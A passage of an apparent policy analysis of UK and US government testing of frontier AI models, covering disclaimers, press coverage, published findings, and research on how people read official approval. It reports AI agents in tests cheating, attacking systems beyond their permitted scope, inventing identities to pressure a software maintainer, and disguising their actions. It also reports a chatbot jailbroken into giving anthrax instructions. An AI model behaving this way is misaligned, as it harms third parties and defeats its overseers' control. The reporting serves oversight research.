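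AISI's disclaimers are also weak because they cover only what AISI means by a test and do not require developers who mention a test to repeat them.

### NIST's rule on the use of its name

The American institute's public description contains no disclaimer like AISI's. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government, there to help with "harnessing and securing" the potential of commercial systems through voluntary agreements. The agency used warmer language in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, its announcement of the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, promising that the agreements would "help advance safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all". A casual reader could easily mistake this hope about the agreements for an endorsement of the companies' models.

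NIST does have a federal regulation about the use of its name. *Use of results or reports*, in the eCFR, grew out of the agency's work on measuring instruments. A test result applies only to one device or specimen at the time of the test. The customer may not use it to suggest that similar items would perform as well, that NIST endorses the manufacturer, or that NIST "guarantees" how the item will perform later. Paragraph (d) bars advertising that refers to NIST or its results in a way that implies approval of a proprietary product, or that is intended to make people use or buy the product because of those results.

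If the whole regulation covered AI models, a developer could not cite a test of one version in support of the next or use CAISI's work to win customers, which would address several of the critics' worries. But it is unclear whether the whole regulation applies. The opening paragraph treats the rules as an agreement that binds NIST's customers when they refer to calibration and test reports, and a developer that lends its model to CAISI is not clearly a customer. Paragraph (d) is more likely to apply, because it concerns any proprietary product and CAISI is part of NIST.

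OpenAI's blog post would be a hard case. The company cites its work with CAISI as a source of confidence in its systems and mentions increased adoption, which comes close to what paragraph (d) prohibits. OpenAI could respond that a post about security is not advertising, that most of the passage on CAISI describes faults, and that the post never claims NIST's approval. The last point seems the strongest, and older guidance supports it. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, encouraged manufacturers to describe factually how their calibrations related to national standards. It objected when they displayed its name prominently in advertising, and it corrected the claim that it "certifies" an organisation's standards. NIST states on an archived web page that its policy is to follow the regulation whenever companies use its name in advertising.

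The regulation specifies no penalty and no procedure for complaints. It is unclear whether NIST has ever invoked it against an AI developer, or whether the testing agreements contain a no-endorsement clause of their own. NIST might also lose access to a developer's next model if it complained.

### What reaches the press

Some reporters give AISI a status it has expressly denied having. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) calls the institute a regulator in its headline and a "watchdog" in its summary, two years after AISI wrote that it was not a regulator. A reader could reasonably assume that a regulator that had examined the model could also have acted against it. Still, the finding was hardly a recommendation, since it concerned the model's improved ability to carry out cyberattacks. MLex, a news service on regulation, also attached AISI's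 statement to the summary, so subscribers could read the institute's own words.

Other coverage omits the tests' limits without misstating anything. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* covered CAISI's May 2026 agreements, including the possibility of testing in classified settings. It did not suggest that CAISI approves models, but it also did not mention that CAISI cannot block a release or that a test is not an endorsement, and it did not explain what happens after a bad result.

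VentureBeat was more enthusiastic about the tests of ChatGPT agent, under a headline that likened the product to a fortress. It called AISI's access to the system "the real breakthrough" and wrote that the results "speak for themselves". Private specialists working for OpenAI had made 16 submissions that exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and VentureBeat wrote that each finding helped engineers to deploy fixes before launch. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had either patched the problem or decided, after review, that its rules allowed the material. This small change makes the process sound more thorough than OpenAI had claimed.

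The lack of a veto was easier to see in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, also called AISI a "watchdog", but the same sentence said that the company had declined to let it test the model, so readers learned at once that developers could refuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quoted the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. It also gave the British government's side, including that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before. Five articles are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation for the difference between them is that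 journalists have more reason to mention AISI's lack of power when a company refuses a test than when it agrees to one.

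## What happened to the findings of government tests

Defenders of access-only testing say that testers can avoid giving false assurance by withholding something, but the effect depends on what they withhold. A tester can withhold its endorsement by refusing to call a model safe or to let a developer use the tester's name in promotion. This counters the charge of false credibility, because the public learns that a test is not an approval. But if the tester keeps its findings from the public, the developer can still announce that the government tested its model, and readers cannot tell whether the model did well or badly. Withholding findings can therefore make false credibility worse, even if the tester never praises the model.

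AISI says it does not endorse the models it tests, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Star. The reporter described AISI staff getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but complied after an algorithm had sent it thousands of prompts. The Times agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons. That decision is easy to defend, because attackers could have used the name to choose their target, but it also meant that the chatbot's customers could not tell from the report that their product was the one affected.

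According to the same report, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Anyone who knows this will not take "tested by AISI" to mean "safe", though they still cannot tell which model is worst.

### AISI's published findings

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its results six days later. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the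 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI concluded from this only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but AISI warned that this did not prove it was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. The caution was justified, as by May a newer version of Mythos had cleared all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

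This is close to the prompt, public and qualified finding, with no verdict on safety, that defenders of testing promise. But it did not affect the release. Anthropic had already limited the model to a small number of partners because of its own test results. AISI directed its practical advice to organisations that might be attacked, telling them to install security updates and control access to their systems.

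AISI's next major disclosure was more embarrassing for both the developers and AISI itself. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) recounts that on 21 July AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations at least some of the time. By cheating, AISI meant that a model tried to complete its task by doing something the instructions ruled out or that went beyond the permitted scope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. A week later, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and discovered that some agents (models that act over many steps without supervision) had been targeting real people.

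AISI published the details on 4 August in its *Incident Report* (2026). It had run one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

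The test conditions partly explain this. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" with open internet access and no classifiers. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI also pointed out that the instructions had identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope.

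AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It published all this within a week of discovering the incident, which is good evidence that it does not simply hide bad news. It is weaker evidence about how AISI treats findings that are easier to keep secret, because other people already knew that something had happened in this case. The agents had contacted strangers and left material on GitHub, a public code-sharing platform.

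The incident report had no known effect on any release. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one, so the test was not tied to a launch. AISI tightened its own controls on internet access and promised live monitoring of its tests.

### The GPT-6 Astra finding

AISI had an adverse result for GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began rolling the model out to the public on 3 September 2026, and published its own account on 28 September. AISI had tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. In simulations with the cyber classifiers off, Astra completed such an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

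AISI then tightened the instructions to limit Astra to the local systems AISI had listed, but the model still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI's main caveat was that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also designed to block such attacks, so 29.2% is not an estimate of what customers should expect.

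The test results were published 25 days after rollout, but the warning was already public on launch day because OpenAI had included the finding in the system card. The security company Socket noted this in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, and added that OpenAI had left the finding out of the launch announcement. In the announcement, OpenAI reported that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one of the company's tests, and Astra 0%. A customer who read only the announcement would have thought that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within bounds, but on AISI's test Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack outside them.

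Both results can be accurate, since the tests differed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the company's claim of better alignment with several other measures, including a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that the pattern fits "whack-a-mole" training, which fixes the faults a company measures but leaves the underlying tendency in place. The post says the pattern is difficult to explain any other way. That seems too strong, because the different settings and instructions may explain at least part of the gap. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

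A developer can publish a finding in full and still give most readers the wrong impression. OpenAI published AISI's result in a long technical document but put its own more flattering comparison in the announcement, much as Milgrom's salesman picks the most favourable facts for a buyer with little time.

AISI's result had no visible effect on Astra's release. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* claims that OpenAI later suspended the launch of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of this kind of behaviour. Even if that is right, AISI's test may not have prompted the decision. The article also presents AISI's work as confirmation of the cyber abilities that OpenAI had highlighted at launch, so an adverse finding about a model's hacking skill can also advertise its power.

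### The December test

AISI published its most recent major finding on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version. AISI gave the Prime Minister the findings after the launch but before he spoke about AI on 30 November.

The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

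AISI again listed many limitations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) mentions that no security team was watching the network, that AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might have done better with a larger budget or a human guide.

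The press reported the numbers less carefully. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, but The Straits Times and TRT Haber both reported just over five hours, and TRT Haber gave a cost of $50. These figures presumably describe an unusually quick run. Readers who took them as typical would overestimate the model's danger rather than be falsely reassured.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards engaged, as they are in public deployment. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter protections against high-risk cyber assistance. The test therefore leaves customers relying on OpenAI's own account of how well those protections work. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public authority on computer security, responded by telling organisations to revisit their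 risk assessments.

### Findings that Washington kept back

In June 2026 administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the American institute, CAISI, to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

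The reported motives concerned control more than any particular result. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others resented his growing influence and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The public lost its means of checking whether the administration was hiding a bad finding about an American model, though none of this shows that it was.

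The halt had at least one exception. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It found that K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. This is the only result on AISI's list after June with CAISI's name on it, and it is favorable to American developers. One case isn't enough to show a policy of publishing only favorable results, and AISI may have been publishing work that was already under way. But if an institute could publish only comparisons that its government liked, the collection would mislead even if each comparison were accurate.

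Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The reports had not resumed by 8 November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press's story, and the White House had not answered the AP's specific questions about the centre. One director of the centre had lost the job within days of his appointment in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

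Critics of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House feared that someone might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press cited no altered finding, so its account is evidence of weaker independence, not of falsified results. But an institute that cannot publish its findings cannot publicly correct a developer who exaggerates them, whoever its staff report to.

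The public must then rely on developers for CAISI's findings, which developers have sometimes disclosed. In its September 2025 post, OpenAI chose to report an unflattering result. CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, in an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let someone take over the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

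Published findings from CAISI seem to have stopped with later models. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found nothing, whether it was looking for something else, or whether the developers left its findings out.

### A framework nobody outside can read

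The voluntary testing framework that the administration completed in August keeps the standard secret as well as the results. The White House withheld the criteria for deciding which models are covered and the method for measuring their cyber capabilities, and planned to share them only with developers and researchers who needed them. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* reports that a White House official told Axios the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. The framework was also expected to cover confidentiality and non-disclosure agreements.

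OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to tportal, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the White House briefing. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already in progress. It added that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join the framework without being able to read it.

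Some of this secrecy may be justified, because disclosure could help attackers or let developers train for the test. Those risks apply much less to the procedure itself, such as what happens after a worrying result. AISI keeps its detailed methods confidential, but it has published its tiers of testing and many of its results. Readers have neither tiers nor results for models that went through the American framework.

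### Models the American government held up

The export controls on Mythos and Fable are the clearest case of a government stopping an AI model, but test results apparently had little to do with the decision. The Commerce Department formally made it, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the president. Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, had reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline.

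The list of officials involved also suggests that the tests mattered little. Politico's list of those in the discussions, which Transformer repeats, includes two cabinet secretaries, Cairncross and several White House aides, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

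Evidence about the models may still have mattered. The Wall Street Journal report attributes the upheaval in the administration's AI policy to models such as Mythos that can carry out cyberattacks, so the models' abilities alarmed officials. Officials may also have relied on Anthropic's own results or on classified work by other agencies. But the record contains no sign that a particular result from the government's designated tester led to the block, or that a better one led officials to relent.

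The administration delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it, again with CAISI only peripherally involved, according to Transformer, which cites no test result as the reason for either decision. The usual criticism of government testing concerns releases that nobody could have blocked, but here the government did hold one up. A customer could reasonably assume that officials had looked into something and were satisfied, but would not know what they had looked into or what had satisfied them. Such an approval may create more unearned confidence than an ordinary test, because the customer is right to think that the government had leverage.

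### Who controls access

In July 2026 Britain's AI minister told Parliament that AISI was getting access before release to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Two months later this was no longer reliably true. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) then relayed Politico's report that the White House had asked both companies not to share three more models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched on 22 September. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every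 new frontier model.

There is only weak evidence that these events were punishment for bad publicity. Anthropic's model had caused 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's August report, and Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model a month later, but that sequence does not establish a motive. Politico's account gives a different explanation for the launches of 22 September. OpenAI's later conduct also counts against retaliation, because it let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release even after AISI published damaging Astra results on 28 September. AISI did not hold back findings to regain its access either, since it published those results only three days after Kelly's article.

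AISI still depends on others for access, and not only on the goodwill of developers. A foreign government can apparently keep AISI from seeing a model before launch by asking an American company to wait, which leaves AISI with no finding to qualify, publish or withhold.

Developers can also influence what a tester does with the access it gets. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing and concentrate on higher-risk evaluations, CyberScoop reported. That is a reasonable response when a test has led agents to target real people, but it also gives the company more say over which tests take place.

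The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had meanwhile discussed CAISI's importance with officials and called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. Critics could take this as a sign that developers value a government label without a veto. OpenAI may also have preferred CAISI's technical staff to security officials who might slow its launches, and it could have had both motives.

### The cases compared

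The table lists the main cases of 2026. "None known" in the last column means that no public account links the finding to a change in a release.

| Case | Finding | Publication | Timing | Consequence for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | Completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts | By AISI, with limits | Six days after the announcement | None known; Anthropic had already restricted the model |
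| AISI on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agents | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | By AISI, including its own mistakes | A week after discovery; not tied to a launch | None known; AISI changed its own controls |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra | Out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs | In OpenAI's system card, then by AISI | Launch day, then 25 days later | None known |
| AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke into a hardened simulated network in all 12 runs | By AISI, with limits | About two weeks after release | None known; new advice to organisations |
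| CAISI on Mythos and Fable | Unknown | None | Tests apparently days before the block | Government blocked the models, apparently with little regard to the tests |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | None | Delay before release | Government delayed the model, then approved it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | No AISI finding before launch, according to reports | None | Companies launched the models on 22 September | None |

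No published finding from a government tester demonstrably stopped or delayed a release in these cases. Nobody outside the institutes can count the tests they have not published, so these cases do not give a success rate. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but hardly any appear in the table. Only four titles on the AI Security Institute's (AISI) list of blog posts for 2026, up to 26 October, name a model under test, and all four posts are about hacking. AISI also runs biological and chemical tests, but no title on the list gives a result from them for a named frontier model.

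The missing cases could support either side. A developer may have quietly fixed or delayed a model after a bad result, in which case testing has done more good than the table shows. A developer may also have released a model despite a bad result that was too sensitive to publish, and the public would know only that the government had tested it.

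## Experiments and surveys on how people read official approval

Whether the government-tested label misleads people depends on what they think it means, and researchers have hardly studied this for frontier AI. There appears to be no published experiment measuring what people infer when told that AISI or CAISI tested a model, and no poll showing how many people believe that governments already vet AI models.

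The closest evidence comes from medicines, food supplements, tobacco and medical AI. Much of it concerns approval by a regulator that could have refused, so it is an imperfect comparison for AI testing without a veto. "Approved" is a stronger word than "tested" and may impress people more. But people who overrate a real approval may be even more mistaken about a test that could not have blocked a release.

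### What the public takes approval to mean

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two American physicians, ran a randomised online trial with 2,944 US adults. A quarter of them wrongly believed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only drugs without serious side effects, according to Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011). More of them, 39%, wrongly believed that the agency approves only "extremely effective" drugs, according to Henry's *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (2011).

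The trial also tested whether a short explanation would change people's choices. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one that the FDA had approved because it lowered cholesterol and one it had approved because it reduced heart attacks. Lower cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want, and it does not always bring that benefit. Participants also chose between a newly approved heartburn drug and one that had been on the market for eight years. For each pair, Schwartz and Woloshin randomly gave people no explanation, a brief explanation of the uncertainty, or advice on which kind of drug to ask for. The heartburn explanation was a single sentence: "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs."

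| Response | No explanation | Brief explanation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would request that drug if a doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Said the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |

The explanation raised the share of participants choosing the better-proven cholesterol drug by 12 percentage points and the share choosing the older heartburn drug by 19 points. Each increase equals about 29% of the people who would otherwise have picked the more uncertain drug. Advice on what to ask for worked no better than the plain explanation.

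This trial is the best evidence that defenders of qualified findings have. It gives some reason to think that a comparable sentence about an AI model would help, such as "the institute that tested this model could not have stopped its release". But 47% of participants still chose the newer heartburn drug after reading the explanation. The choices were also hypothetical, as Schwartz and Woloshin acknowledged. And participants read the explanation as part of the survey, whereas a customer choosing an AI model would have to come across AISI's caveats at the right moment.

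The earlier worked example is based on the assumption that a quarter of readers wrongly believe the government has a veto. Schwartz and Woloshin's results make that share plausible, though they do not measure it.

Interviews give a better sense of how varied the misreadings are. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, almost all the patients knew the FDA approves new cancer drugs, but few knew there are different routes to approval. Many understood approval to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which is about right. Others assumed that it "helps most people" or was "better than the standard of care". Some were sceptical and did not expect an approved drug to suit them. People probably interpret "tested by the government" in even more varied ways, because unlike "approved" it has no legal definition.

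### The word "breakthrough"

The FDA calls some drugs still in development "breakthrough therapies" when early evidence suggests an advantage over existing treatments. The designation can speed up approval, but it does not establish that the drug works. Like a government test of an AI model, it means that an official body has examined a product without reaching a final verdict.

In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues tested how the public interprets the word "breakthrough". Participants read one of several descriptions of a lung cancer drug. In the plainest version, according to The Rheumatologist, participants read that tumours shrank in about half of the patients, that the effect lasted seven months, and that side effects included nausea and vomiting. Other versions gave the same facts but added the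 word "breakthrough" or "promising".

When either word was added to the facts about the drug, about 25% of readers thought it was "very effective", compared with 11% of those who read only the facts, according to Fierce Pharma's *JAMA*. Up to 60% called the evidence "strong", compared with 43% of the facts-only group. AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015) adds that both words raised expectations more than saying that the drug had met the criteria for the designation.

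People may have responded to praise more than to the authority of the FDA, since "promising", an ordinary adjective with no official status, worked about as well as "breakthrough". Critics of AI testing could cite this result, but it doesn't prove that official labels inflate confidence. A bare statement that AISI tested a model contains no praise, so it might raise confidence much less. OpenAI's claim that its work with the institutes strengthens confidence in its systems is closer to what Krishnamurti tested.

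Krishnamurti thought that simple, clearly worded disclosures could reduce some of the misjudgement (Reuters, 2015). Joseph Ross and Rita Redberg, who wrote an editorial about the trial, doubted that the label was worth keeping. They wanted Congress and the FDA to drop such terms and demand better clinical evidence.

### Whether disclaimers work

Much of the defence of access-only testing relies on disclaimers like AISI's. The disclaimer researchers have studied most closely is the one on American food supplements.

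The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies sell supplements without FDA approval. If a label claims that a product supports a bodily function, it must carry the sentence "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and state that the product is not meant to treat or prevent disease. A reader who understands this disclaimer knows that no government body has vouched for the claim, which is roughly what AISI wants readers to understand about its tests.

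Most readers seem to take no notice of the disclaimer on supplements. In two experiments published in 2007, Mason, Scammon and Fang found that it generally did not change beliefs about the supplements' safety or effectiveness. Heavy users responded differently from light users and non-users, so an average can hide differences between groups.

Aaron Kesselheim and two colleagues reviewed 11 studies for the journal *Health Affairs* in 2015. According to the trade magazine MM+M, they too found that the disclaimer had no effect on how safe people thought a supplement was, and that many people dismissed it as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, in Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter, reports that consumers wrongly believed the government guarantees that supplements are safe and effective, even though the labels say it has not evaluated them.

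The same review found that FDA approval did make people think a product was safer. On that evidence, people notice official backing when they are told about it but overlook its absence, which is what critics of the government-tested label fear. But in a separate experiment on supplements, information about FDA approval had no statistically significant effect on beliefs about safety or effectiveness. In a companion experiment, people who were taught how the 1994 law works rated supplements as less safe and less effective than a control group did.

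That last result may explain why Schwartz and Woloshin's explanations worked when the supplement disclaimer did not. People who assume that someone checked a product before it went on sale learn little from a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated one statement on the label. The explanations in the drug trial gave people a reason to be careful. AISI's statement that it does not designate systems as safe is more like the supplement disclaimer, because it makes sense only to people who already know that nobody else in government does so either.

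In *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, Green and Armstrong (2012) found no evidence from 18 experiments that consumers benefit from disclaimers that governments require, and reported that the disclaimers caused confusion. Schwartz and Woloshin's much more encouraging trial is a good reason not to extend this finding to every kind of explanation. A sentence written to inform people and tested on them beforehand may work better than a standard disclaimer that a seller prints because the law requires it.

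### Conveying how strong the evidence is

AISI's qualified findings are meant to tell readers how much they can rely on a result, which is a more ambitious aim than a disclaimer's. Research on health claims for food suggests that this is difficult to convey.

American courts struck down the FDA's outright ban on health claims with weak scientific support, so sellers may make some of these claims if they qualify them. R. Dennis Murphy, of the Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, tested how people read such qualifications in print advertisements. The wording could change how certain the science seemed to people, but none of the disclaimers he tested, in real or invented advertisements, conveyed that the evidence had serious limitations.

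Another experiment compared ways of describing the strength of the science behind a claim. Report-card grades conveyed the intended strength better than sentences that relied on adjectives, which failed to convey it, but the grades also had unintended effects on how certain the science seemed. This suggests that words such as "preliminary" and "not comprehensive", which AISI has used about its tests, may not convey what it intends. Its numerical results may be easier to follow, but readers still need to know whether 3 successes in 10 attempts is a lot.

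It also matters who writes the qualification. *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* tested seven versions of a claim that green tea may reduce the risk of cancer on 1,335 participants. The tea manufacturer, Fleminger, had written three of them, and the FDA or a federal court had written or approved the rest. Fleminger's versions made people think there was more evidence for the claim, and made them more inclined to buy the tea, than the other versions did. AI developers write their own system cards, so they could word the qualifications about government testing in a similarly favorable way.

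People can also draw a specific conclusion from a vague phrase. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) randomly showed 4,403 US adults different labels for fish oil and for a supplement that does not exist. Those who saw a phrase such as "heart health" or "brain health" were more likely to believe that the product prevented or treated particular diseases, even for the invented supplement, about which they could have had no earlier opinion. A launch post that mentions "safety testing" by a government institute might similarly lead readers to believe that a model is free of a few dangers because someone examined it for them.

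### "FDA Approved" tobacco

*Nonsmokers' responses to new warning labels on smokeless tobacco and electronic cigarettes* (Popova and Ling, 2014) tested official approval on a type of product that people already distrust. The online experiment put the phrase "FDA Approved" on advertisements, although the law forbids companies to market the tobacco products it covers that way.

The experiment randomly assigned 483 US adults who did not use tobacco to six groups. Five groups saw advertisements for moist snuff, snus (a small pouch of tobacco placed between lip and gum) and e-cigarettes. Each of these groups saw a different version of the advertisements, with an "FDA Approved" label, a "lower risk" label proposed by the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, a text warning, a graphic warning, or no label. The sixth group saw advertisements for unrelated goods. Everyone rated how harmful the tobacco products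 were, from 1 to 9, before and after seeing the advertisements.

Among people who saw "FDA Approved", the average harm rating for snus fell from 7.44 to 6.98. The ratings for moist snuff and e-cigarettes barely changed and, if anything, rose. Popova and Ling report the snus result as evidence that the label lowers perceived harm, but the evidence is weak. Their overall test found no significant difference between the six groups in how snus ratings changed (p = 0.78), and with three products and six groups, one or two shifts of this size could easily arise by chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many people asked for a free sample.

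Warnings had clearer effects. The graphic warning raised the harm rating for e-cigarettes from 4.33 to 5.67, and the plain sentence "This product is not a safe alternative to cigarettes" raised it from 5.51 to 5.96. A direct statement of danger may therefore change how people judge risk even when a statement about what a regulator has or hasn't done does not. AISI's reports of what a model did in its tests, such as attacking software outside the permitted scope, are closer to a warning than its general disclaimers are.

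### Labels on AI products

Research on labels for AI itself has produced mixed results. Scharowski and colleagues reported in 2023 that certification labels could increase people's trust in AI, but Wischnewski and colleagues found no evidence of an increase. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Wischnewski and colleagues suggested that trust has a tipping point, with labels helping most when a system seems moderately trustworthy and much less when it already seems very good or very bad. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes the theory a little differently, with labels able to raise trust only in systems below a certain threshold.

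Under either version, a government test would add little credibility to a product people already trust and more to one they are unsure about. Most of the developers that AISI and CAISI test are famous companies with millions of users, so the label may change fewer minds than critics suppose. But this is only an inference from a theory that researchers brought in to explain an unexpected result.

People's stated views of certificates can also differ from how they react to them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites survey data from Todd and Seay (2020) in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors (programs that give automated financial advice) called certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. A survey asking whether people value government testing of AI would probably get similarly favourable answers, but it would not show whether a government-tested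 label changed their behaviour.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of three specific scenarios, but it led them to expect the technology to be easier to use and to credit it with something like benevolence. Because the experiment compared two favourable words, it does not show how either would compare with no label. Still, the results raise the possibility that a label improves a product's general image without affecting any particular decision.

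The largest of these AI experiments concerns medicine. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents imagined having a rash that an AI model would diagnose from a photograph. They then chose between pairs of clinic visits that differed at random in six respects, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered.

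| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
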